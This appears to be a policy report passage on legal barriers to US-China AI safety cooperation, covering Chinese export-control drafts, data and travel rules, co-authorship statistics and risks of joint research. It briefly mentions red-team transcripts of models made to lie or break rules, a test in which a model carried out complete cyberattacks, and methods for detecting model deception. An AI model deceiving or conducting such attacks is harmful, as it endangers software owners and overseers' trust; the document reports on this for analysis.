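A Chinese laboratory would have to apply before it had worked out the details of a joint test, when it might not yet know what it wanted to send. The regulations apply to transfers through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation". It is unclear whether an unpaid exchange between two universities counts.

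### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would prohibit exporting AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The draft also covers some technologies for AI models, agents and computing clusters.

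If a company installed a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad, the ministries would count that as an export. Letting foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or an API (which lets outside software send requests to the model) would not count. The controls would also exclude technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

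The exemption for public technology may not cover future open-weight releases. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if they were all exempt. A company might therefore need a licence the first time it published a model containing restricted technology.

A Chinese export control on models that are good at finding vulnerabilities could keep them from criminals, but also from foreign safety researchers who want to know how dangerous they are. American testers could study the hacking skills of GLM-5.3 because Z.ai, listed as Zhipu on the US Entity List, published the model's weights in August. In one set of tests, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview.

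Chinese officials had been considering limits for months. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Pakistan Today's *China weighs tighter export curbs on AI and chips* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were also considering controls on training data.

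Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The 2025 edition applies until the ministries issue a final catalogue. Since 16 October, exporters have also had to register certain technology transfers in advance.

### Data, secrets and espionage

Other laws can apply to data even when it contains no controlled technology. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires special protection for "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Article 36 also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without government approval. The European Commission's AI Office might well count as such a body because it enforces the EU's AI Act, though a university in London would not.

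Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it exports important data. It also needs one to export, within a year, ordinary personal information on more than a million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers may need a standard contract or a certificate. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither personal information nor important data.

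China also widened its secrecy and counter-espionage laws. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining that phrase. The State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. Many Chinese safety laboratories are state institutes, so an unpublished report on how a government body tests models could count as a work secret.

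### What a Chinese laboratory could send a foreign tester

The table applies these rules to a laboratory in Shanghai and a private testing firm in London, as of early December 2026.

| What the laboratory shares | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of attempts to make a model lie or break its rules | Usually none |
| Transcripts with attack code or unpublished software flaws | Possibly an export licence, and a separate ban on disclosing flaws |
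| Anonymous reports of incidents | None, unless they contain important data or secrets |
| Incident records that identify users | Users' consent, and often a contract or review |
| Unreleased weights | Unclear now, and a licence under the draft if they contain restricted technology |
| Access to an unreleased model through an API | Not a technology export under the draft |

*Red-team transcripts* record attempts to make a model misbehave. If the laboratory's own staff wrote the questions, the transcripts contain no users' personal information, so those about lying or flattery are in principle easy to share. Transcripts in which the model found a real weakness in someone's software are harder to share. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden vulnerability researchers to give details of an undisclosed flaw in a hardware or software product to foreigners other than the product's supplier.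 The Shanghai laboratory could warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but could not send a transcript detailing it to the London firm.

*User incident records* are more sensitive because people tell chatbots about their health, money and families. If the laboratory removes everything that could identify the users, the limits on exporting personal information no longer apply. This can be difficult with long conversations, and the removed details may be needed to understand what went wrong. The regulator appears to take such transfers seriously. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, cites a Gizmodo report of 23 September that the regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

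For *unreleased weights*, the law is probably less of an obstacle today than the company's own interests. No developer wants to hand its best model to outsiders, and the July talks gave Chinese companies another reason to refuse. The draft exempts remote access, so the London firm could test the model while the weights stayed in Shanghai. American export law permits a similar arrangement. But a tester who can only send questions cannot examine the model's internals, so some methods for detecting deception would not work.

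### Travel by AI staff

Chinese officials discouraged travel before they wrote a rule about it. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, but had not formally banned travel there. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage over China. The Information reported later that month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports.

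The limits then became stricter. According to Bloomberg's report of 28 September 2026, relayed by InternetUA, China had restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. The spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and none cites a published order.

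The written rule took effect on 15 September 2026 as part of wider regulations on entering and leaving China. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other national authorities stop a citizen from leaving if that person has violated export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Other bans in the same article last six months to three years, but this one has no stated time limit. As of 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying it and no reported case of its use (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026).

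The new rule does not explain the travel limits Bloomberg described, because it applies only to people who have broken a rule. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advise that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer. Yet Bloomberg's sources described restrictions on people in particular jobs and on their children. Officials could be relying on the Counter-Espionage Law, which lets the state security ministry bar a citizen from leaving for a period if the trip might endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. They could also simply be telling companies to restrict travel, and companies have strong reasons to obey.

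The tightest limits seem to fall on company engineers, who are also the people who know which safeguards failed inside an unreleased model. Other safety experts can still travel, since a Concordia AI delegation visited San Francisco in October 2026, after the new rule took effect. But Concordia does not build frontier models, so the trip shows little about whether DeepSeek's staff may travel. An Anthropic engineer who wants to compare notes with them may find it easier to meet in Shanghai.

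### Foreign access to Chinese databases

In April 2023 CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. It told subscribers that it was complying with the rules on sending data abroad. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had become alarmed by American think tanks' use of public Chinese sources to write about subjects such as military-civil fusion.

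Foreign AI safety researchers probably lost little technical knowledge, since Chinese laboratories put many of their important papers online in English and CNKI continued to offer journal articles. The loss is greater for people who study Chinese institutions. American universities must check whether a possible partner does military research, and dissertations are a good place to look. Cautious universities are more likely to refuse a partnership when they can find less information.

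### Retaliation after the July listings

China has not answered the Pentagon's July 2026 listing of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong with an equivalent ban. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, promised on 29 July to take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese research institutions but did not name any.

On 5 August the ministry banned everyone in China from dealing or cooperating with six American organisations, including the supply-chain company Altana and the group Human Rights in China. Its stated reason was their support for American sanctions over forced labour, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). It listed a seventh organisation the same day for supporting American limits on imported robots, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). None of the seven is a university.

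China had responded more directly in June to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Its commerce ministry put 10 American organisations on an export blacklist (MOFCOM, 2026), and China took government procurement measures against 46 American companies. China may have held back in July because banning American universities would also have hurt Chinese researchers who want to work with them.

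The August ban covers "any transactions, cooperation or other related activities". If China listed a Western laboratory on similar terms, Chinese scientists would be barred from writing papers with it, whereas the US Entity List does not prohibit co-authorship. Under the new border rules, immigration officials can also refuse entry to foreigners on China's countermeasures lists.

Western institutions may also face legal risk in China for obeying American restrictions. In June, China's Supreme People's Court publicised a ruling against a Singaporean shipping company that had refused to deliver a cargo because of foreign sanctions on a Chinese firm. The company had to pay compensation even though Singaporean law governed its contract, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). A university that abandoned a signed agreement with a Chinese partner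 because of US sanctions might face a similar claim, especially if it had a campus or money in China. It is less clear whether a Chinese court would treat an American funder's grant conditions as sanctions.

### Beijing's reasons

The commerce ministry justified the October draft partly on safety grounds, arguing that AI that writes its own malicious software could threaten critical infrastructure. It described the revision as routine and said it wanted to preserve normal technological cooperation. The safety argument is hard to dismiss, because American companies limit access to their most capable models out of the same concern. But it does not explain the draft's controls on solar technology or the requirement that an engineer's family get permission to go on holiday.

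Competition explains more of China's limits. According to Bloomberg, Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore, increased officials' fear of losing technology and people. China blocked the deal in April 2026. After China announced the border rules, the consultancy Trivium wrote that they showed how serious the country was about keeping key technical knowledge at home (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

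The government presents those rules as protection for travellers. In Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the government listed citizens' rights among the rules' aims, and the internet regulator said they would not affect ordinary trips. In China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, argued that better risk warnings and clearer ways to appeal would make people feel safer abroad.

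Chinese scholars have been more willing to criticise American limits than China's own. In CCPIT's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute under the commerce ministry, predicted that the Pentagon's July list would harm innovation worldwide. Cai Qingfeng, an economist at Xiamen University, called on both countries to reject zero-sum thinking. Neither works on AI safety. A Chinese AI researcher who disliked the travel limits would take a risk by saying so publicly, so the lack of public complaints does not mean researchers support them.

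### Published rules and official discretion

China relies more on official discretion, and the United States more on law, but the difference is easy to overstate. China publishes its technology catalogue and invites comments on changes. The United States keeps secret the list of universities it uses under Proclamation 10043, and its courts rarely review visa refusals.

The difference between Chinese and American controls is clearest when someone wants to challenge a decision. WuXi AppTec got off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies by going to court. Under China's Export Control Law, a company refused a licence may appeal within the government, but the outcome is final. Security reviews under the Data Security Law are also final. American companies also have trouble challenging export licence refusals in court, because Congress exempted most of those decisions from ordinary judicial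 review.

The new border rules give a person barred from leaving the right to written reasons and an explanation of how to appeal. Officials may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of a ban only at the airport. Someone whose employer refuses to return a passport has no official decision to appeal.

Discretion can also help an exchange, because a Chinese official who wants a joint safety test to go ahead may be able to approve it without meeting a standard as strict as NASA's "no risk" test. But a foreign laboratory cannot look up in advance whether its Chinese partners will get permission to travel, and officials could withdraw that permission the week before the meeting.

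## What co-authorship shows

Joint papers are the main evidence on whether contact between Chinese and Western researchers has fallen, because publication databases record them, while nobody counts visits, calls or abandoned projects. Across all of science, the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors has dropped by almost a fifth since 2017. The number of joint AI papers has held up much better, though it has not kept pace with the field's growth. There seems to be no recent count of joint papers on AI safety alone. American investigations of scientists probably caused part of the overall fall, but no study separates the effect of export controls, lists or visa rules from everything else that changed.

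### How a joint paper is counted

Databases assign a paper to countries by the addresses its authors give, usually those of their employers, regardless of nationality. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Berkeley and an American at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counts as purely American, while one by two Chinese citizens, at Stanford and Tsinghua, counts as joint. A single author with posts in both countries can also make a paper joint.

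Most published figures use whole counting, in which a paper counts once for every country that appears on it. Poleg, who runs a public data dashboard, counts this way and finds that Chinese institutions appeared on about twice as many AI papers in 2025 as American institutions did. Fractional counting divides each paper among its authors instead. A paper with four authors at Berkeley and one at Tsinghua would count as four-fifths American and one-fifth Chinese, whereas whole counting would treat it the same as a paper whose authors were split evenly between the two countries.

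Papers with very many authors distort whole counts most. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay from 2026, mentions a statement of safety research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries signed in Singapore. If a database treated all the signatories as authors, that document would count as a joint paper for each of the 55 pairs of countries, including pairs whose signatories never exchanged a message.

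The number of joint papers can also rise while their share falls. Suppose Chinese output triples, American output grows by a quarter, and the two countries write half as many joint papers again:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 100 | 150 |
| All Chinese papers | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 5% |
| All American papers | 2,000 | 2,500 |
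| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 5% | 6% |

A journalist could truthfully report that cooperation had grown by half, that it had halved, or that it had edged up.

China's research with foreigners in general has followed a similar pattern. In 2018, 26.6% of China's papers in one large database, about 110,000, had a foreign co-author, according to Scientific American. By 2023 that share had dropped by 7.2%, while China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000. If the drop is in percentage points, as seems likely, Chinese scientists wrote roughly 147,000 papers with foreigners in 2023, a third more than at the supposed peak in 2018.

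Counts also miss some joint work. According to the *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, its data omit many papers in Chinese. The observatory also leaves out any year in which two countries published fewer than 25 papers together, so joint work in a narrow specialism could be missing from its data. No database of papers includes the workshop that the American Safe AI Forum held with Chinese scholars at Fudan in March 2026, or the glossary of AI terms that Brookings and Tsinghua wrote together.

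### The fall across all of science

Chinese scientists overtook the British as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors in 2015, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. The most widely quoted figures for later years come from Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. Using National Science Foundation data, they found that the number of joint papers fell 18%, from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Data from the company Clarivate also show a drop of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024.

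American scientists did not cut back on foreign collaboration in general. Between 2017 and 2024, their joint papers with colleagues in the European Union rose 21%, those with colleagues in India nearly doubled, and those with colleagues in Japan stayed about level.

The drop looks steeper as a share of China's international collaborations. Kan and Meghjani, in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*, report an Australian think tank's analysis of more than seven million papers on 74 technologies. Americans took part in a quarter of China's international collaborations, down from more than half ten years earlier. But China's share of all research in these fields had also grown, from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. American research could not have grown fast enough for Americans to remain partners in half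 of China's international collaborations.

Simon and Wagner also compared research fields over ten years. Joint papers on genetic epidemiology rose by 78% and those on geophysics and gravity by 43%, while those on "advanced neural network applications" and on advanced wireless technology each fell by 54%. They conclude that scientists have deliberately narrowed their cooperation in sensitive fields.

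That explanation fits wireless technology well, but it fits some other subjects on the same list less well. Joint papers on a chemical method of treating water and on urban transport both fell by 46%, and neither subject is obviously sensitive for military reasons. Subject labels also go out of date. Joint papers on topic modelling, an older technique for sorting texts by theme, fell by 51%, but researchers everywhere have been replacing it with large language models. Some of the missing neural-network papers may likewise have been given a newer label, so the 54% figure does not show that joint AI research has halved.

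### More AI papers, but a weaker tie

The newest figures for AI come from NeurIPS, the conference at the centre of the sanctions dispute. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted 141 papers with both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the 2025 meeting, up from 134 among 4,497 a year earlier. The number rose by 5%, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. They could also be due to error, because the reporter searched the author lists with a script written by an AI coding tool and checked as many results as possible, but not all, by hand.

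The 141 papers are only about one in 38, but they show that collaboration between the two countries is more common across the field than Ren Mengye of New York University suggested. Ren told The Wire China of seeing "very few, if any, collaborations." A NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that students and supervisors often keep working together long after the student has left. If many of the 141 papers come from such relationships, the count could stay steady for years after new partnerships stopped forming.

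Earlier counts disagree about whether American and Chinese scientists were still writing more AI papers together after 2019. ETO found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% between 2020 and 2021, even though joint papers across all fields fell. But Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications in a different database, told The Wire China that the partnership in AI had peaked in 2019. The counts may differ because databases cover different conferences, or because Zhang meant the share of papers that were joint rather than the number.

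In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) tried to avoid the problems with counts and shares by asking how many joint papers one would expect, using nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. A raw count hides how much collaboration with France matters to Tunisia. In 2021, Tunisia wrote only 52 papers with France, compared with Italy's 198, but these made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers and only 5% of Italy's.

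Their method works as follows:

1. For each year, they drew a network in which the link between two countries was as heavy as the number of papers they had written together.
2. They generated 500 random versions of it. On average, each country kept its number of partner countries and its total of joint papers, but chance decided who worked with whom.
3. The average across these versions gave the expected number of joint papers for each pair.
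4. They subtracted the expected number from the real one and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the random versions varied.

If the random versions averaged 1,000 joint papers with a standard deviation of 100, and the two countries actually wrote 700, the score would be −3. Gallo and colleagues treat a score above 2 as a significantly strong tie.

Since 2008 the United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries, and the number kept rising through 2021, when the data end. The number expected from random networks rose faster, so the score comparing the two fell over the two decades from 2000. Two other ways of generating the random networks gave the same result.

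Gallo and colleagues infer that the two countries are "holding back" from each other, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The score was already falling in the 2000s, when Washington still encouraged scientific ties with China. The most productive AI countries in general also drifted apart by the same measure, including the largest producers in Europe, even though France and Germany, for example, have no entity lists aimed at each other's universities. Some of the American-Chinese gap may therefore come from how large research countries behave rather than from politics, perhaps because their scientists find enough partners at home.

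### Citations and third countries

Citations follow the same pattern as papers. American and Chinese AI researchers cited each other more often every year, but less often than the model predicted. Gallo and colleagues combined citations in both directions, so their score does not show whose citations fell short. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined each direction separately for science more broadly, and found that Chinese scientists' use of American work fell sharply while Americans cited Chinese work as readily as before.

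AI papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers tend to be influential, according to *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024). This does not prove that collaboration made the papers better, because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and a joint paper has colleagues in two countries who are likely to cite it.

Chinese and American researchers also use each other's models, and citation counts can understate this. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models played a key part in 106 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with Chinese authors, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors.

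Between 2000 and 2021, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both the United States and China in AI research, by the measure Gallo and colleagues use. Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan drew closer to China and further from the United States. In the last five years of the data, the United States still had significantly strong ties to 46 countries, while China had such ties to 17, mostly neighbours or longtime partners such as Pakistan.

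A country can move away from China on this measure while its researchers still co-author many papers with Chinese colleagues. Britain publishes more AI papers with Chinese co-authors than any other country except the United States, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

### Papers on AI safety alone

The longest series on co-authorship of safety papers comes from Bucknall and colleagues. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American safety papers and stayed ahead for the rest of the series. Bucknall and colleagues used whole counting, so a paper by authors in California, Oxford and Beijing counts for both Britain and China. Their series ends in 2022, when chatbots were turning safety into a much larger field, and before American research funders began to ban work with listed Chinese universities.

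Newer figures cover each country's output but not their joint papers. ETO counted 11,829 English-language safety papers with an American institution between 2019 and 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Over that period, the yearly number grew by 66% for American institutions and 365% for Chinese ones. Joint papers would have had to more than quadruple in five years to keep their share of Chinese output, which would have been surprising even without any new laws.

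These totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the observatory trained a model to recognise relevant papers under a deliberately broad definition, and that the model makes mistakes. It identified more than 1,100 Chinese papers a year on average. Concordia AI's narrower count, of Chinese papers on frontier models, was only about 180 a year in early 2024. A count of joint papers could vary just as widely.

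The nearest recent evidence concerns AI bias, a neighbouring subject that some definitions of safety include. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 29 papers co-written by American and British authors, 17 by Americans and Canadians, 14 by Americans and Germans, and 13 by Americans and Chinese. China thus ranked fourth among American partners. Bias research often deals with one society's laws and prejudices, so Americans may be more inclined to choose British or Canadian partners for it than for a study of model deception. The 13 American-Chinese papers made up over a fifth of China's 60 papers on the subject but only about 3% of America's 389. In a complete break, Chinese researchers would lose a far larger share of their work in this field than Americans would.

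### Investigations and fear

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies but, according to The Wire China, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. In 2018 the NIH, which funds medical research, also began asking universities about grant holders who might have hidden foreign posts or funding. Both campaigns enforced existing rules on honesty and disclosure, and neither made it illegal to co-author a paper with a researcher in China.

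The best test of the effect of the NIH investigations is *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), which followed more than 113,000 US-based scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The gap was larger when the researchers gave more weight to influential papers.

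This comparison controls for anything that affected all internationally minded scientists equally, such as laboratory closures in 2020. The NIH investigated only a few hundred people, so much of the effect probably came from scientists whom nobody had accused of anything. But the study covers medical and biological research, which depends on NIH money far more than AI research does, and it measures how much scientists published, not how many papers they wrote with co-authors in China.

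Studies of the wider political tension have similar findings. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans turned to other partners after the China Initiative began, and that the average quality of their papers fell. Flynn and colleagues estimate that hostility in the United States reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists there by 2 to 6%, a real but modest loss. None of these studies gives separate results for AI research.

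Surveys suggest that the investigations may also have affected people who were never under suspicion. Lee and Li found in *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021) that about half of the scientists of Chinese descent they surveyed felt considerable fear or anxiety about surveillance by the American government, compared with about 12% of other scientists. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and that 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. Worried people had more reason to reply, so the percentages may be too high for the whole group, but this bias less easily explains the gap Lee and Li found between scientists of Chinese descent and other scientists.

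AI researchers describe the same caution. A computer science professor at a leading American public university, whose research is all public, told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Fear also affects travel from the West to China. According to Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*, the astrophysicist Simon White said that Western researchers now take throwaway phones and a separate laptop to China.

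Whether a decline caused by fear counts as an effect of the law is partly a matter of definition. Prosecutions under real statutes gave these scientists more to fear. But a researcher who drops a lawful project out of fear is over-complying, and repealing a ban on something else would not bring that project back.

### Other explanations

Joint papers across all of science peaked in 2017, more than two years before the pandemic closed borders and laboratories. The closures must have prevented some partnerships from forming, and China kept its borders shut until January 2023. But Japan also kept most foreigners out until late 2022, and its joint output with the United States hardly changed.

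The China Initiative's timing also makes it a very unlikely cause of the first part of the downturn. It began in November 2018, and Simon and Wagner note that papers often take years to appear. But it could well have turned a pause into a lasting decline.

*China's larger domestic field* explains a fall in the share of joint papers better than a fall in their number. Chinese scientists who once needed a foreign partner may now find one at home. In AI, where the number of joint papers kept rising until at least 2021, this could account for most of the apparent weakening. It explains less well why the score calculated by Gallo and colleagues fell, since they based their expectations on international papers and ignored purely Chinese ones. Nor does it explain why scientists across all fields wrote 10,000 fewer joint papers in 2022 than in 2017. China has not given up foreign partners in general.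 A Clarivate report summarised by Library Learning Space (2025) describes its collaborations around the world as "burgeoning".

Company secrecy matters more in AI safety than in most sciences. If OpenAI and DeepSeek keep their test results private, their staff cannot appear on a joint paper, whatever the law allows. Secrecy could affect many papers, since ETO counts 326 safety papers from Microsoft alone between 2019 and 2024, and 162 from Tencent. It should reduce American companies' joint papers with British authors as well as with Chinese ones. Comparing the two would show how much of the change in co-authorship with China came from secrecy and how much from factors specific to China, but nobody appears to have made this comparison.

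The number of joint papers can change when researchers change affiliation, even if the same people keep working together. After the investigations, a professor at an American university had good reason to give up a second post in China. If that post had been the only Chinese affiliation on the professor's papers, later ones no longer counted as joint. Conversely, when a researcher moves home from Berkeley to Tsinghua and keeps writing with old colleagues, their papers start to count as joint.

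Chinese choices also play a part. Simon and Wagner report that some research groups in China now avoid American partners because such ties could hurt their careers. They see this mainly as a reaction to American suspicion, but Beijing has its own reasons to want independence. Co-authorship data don't show which side backed out of a joint paper that was never written.

American suspicion of China probably explains a substantial part of the fall in co-authorship across science as a whole. American ties with other countries held steady or grew, and the studies with comparison groups agree on the direction of the effect. The case is much weaker for AI, where the number of joint papers had not clearly fallen by 2025. Less can be attributed to export controls or restricted-entity lists in particular, because for most of these years they did not forbid anyone to write a paper intended for publication.

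### Testing the rules of 2026

Hu Dingkun, the *Science and Technology Daily* writer who criticised the National Science Foundation's planned ban, uses the Quincy Institute's 20% figure to argue that cutting ties has failed to slow Chinese science. Hu also predicts that the ban will scare American scientists away from projects it does not cover, including those with unlisted Chinese partners. This is plausible but cannot be tested with the existing record.

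Even the papers at NeurIPS in December 2026 are too early to show whether the Pentagon's listing of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong affected co-authorship, because the May submission deadline was more than two months before the listing. If the number of joint papers drops in 2026, the sanctions dispute in March and the Chinese boycott that followed are a likelier cause than the listing. The 2027 conferences will provide the first useful figures, and journals will take longer.

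A researcher could then compare how the number of American papers written with Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong changed after July 2026 with the change for Tsinghua and Peking, which were apparently still unlisted. A fall only at the listed universities would suggest that the list caused it. But Americans may move projects from Fudan to Tsinghua, which would make the comparison exaggerate the loss of cooperation. If they become wary of all Chinese partners, as Hu expects, papers with all four universities would fall and the comparison would miss most of the loss. Adding a group of universities in Singapore would help to detect this wider fall.

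The number of papers from any one institution will also be small. WIRED's 141 papers were spread across every Chinese institution at the conference. If Fudan accounted for ten of them, a fall to six the next year could be chance, and it would take several years of papers to tell whether the decline was real.

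## Whether sharing safety research also strengthens a rival

Many of the American restrictions assume that joint research might help a rival's military. For safety work, the argument is that a method for making a model more reliable also makes it more useful, including to soldiers. Co-authorship counts cannot show whether joint papers that were never written would have had military value.

Chinese military writers give some support to the argument that sharing safety research strengthens a rival. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of these writers had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough, because it might fire on friendly troops, escalate a conflict or fight less well. CSET notes that they also seemed worried about how poorly the armed forces test such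 systems. A foreign expert who taught a Chinese laboratory to test models properly could therefore be helping with something the military finds hard.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, reviews thousands of Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds that the military wants AI for every domain of warfare, including tools to help commanders make decisions. But Americans also have an interest in Chinese military AI not starting a war by mistake. Whether sharing does more good than harm depends on what the researchers share.

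### Four risks of a joint project

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work together on AI safety:

1. The work may advance what AI can do everywhere, which matters to a country that wanted those advances for itself.
2. It may advance the rival's abilities more than one's own. This mainly worries the country in the lead.
3. It may reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as a country's digital infrastructure.
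4. It may give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by misusing shared computers.

They then rate each risk for four areas of research:

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
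| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is higher than moderate. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some of the people who made them have a stake in more exchange. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works at the Safe AI Forum, which has organised meetings with Chinese researchers.

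*Verification* here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. The check doesn't improve the model, and the two sides can agree in advance on what it may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Some risk remains, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its owner guards it, and a partner who helps design the check could secretly build in a way to cheat. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make cheating harder. Joint development also has an advantage, since neither side is likely to trust a check that the other designed alone. But as of 2025, many of these tools were at an early stage, and methods for proving mathematically how software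 will behave did not yet work on language models.

*Protocols* are agreed procedures and standards. They might cover what counts as an AI incident, when a model is too dangerous to release, or how a company should protect its weights. Writing them mostly means organising what both sides already know, so a rival learns little it could use. A government may still try to shape a standard to suit its own companies.

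Protocols get the best ratings largely because they involve little new knowledge, which also limits what either side can gain from them. Bucknall and colleagues rated how safe cooperation would be in each of the four areas but did not try to compare the benefits, so cooperation may be more useful in an area they rated as less safe.

The other two areas carry more risk. Someone could use a shared computing cluster to build a harmful system, although the partners would have some chance of noticing. The risk of joint evaluations depends mostly on what they test. Testing a model for biased answers reveals little of military value, but testing whether it can carry out a cyberattack may require one side to share what it knows about attacks.

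### Seat belts and brakes

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, compares AI safety improvements to seat belts and brakes, which protect drivers but may also let them drive faster and more dangerously. If China could control its AI better, it might use it in more weapons and essential services. That would make China a stronger competitor, and it could also cause accidents if the improved AI was still not reliable enough for its new uses.

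RAND therefore thinks the safer choice may be to avoid technical cooperation and talk about subjects such as risk management, red lines and how to run a safety institute. Americans might learn more than they taught, because in January 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. RAND admits that some of these conversations could also help China to "drive faster", but they would reveal fewer technical details.

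Such talks would have some common ground. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and found that both countries were concerned about transparency and reliability. But the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and President Trump has since revoked one of the main American ones, Biden's order on safe AI. Sharing research on reliability could also help the Chinese military.

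One objection to withholding safety techniques is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of them anyway. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This reply was stronger in early 2025, when RAND could describe the United States as clearly ahead in technical safety. Chinese researchers have since published far more on the subject, so Americans who avoid technical exchanges now miss out on more.

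Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, would weigh a technique's gain in safety against its gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to use it. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale. It also does not fully answer the point about brakes, because the 2% covers only the change in the model itself, not the extra tasks, including military ones, that its owner might give it once it was 25% safer.

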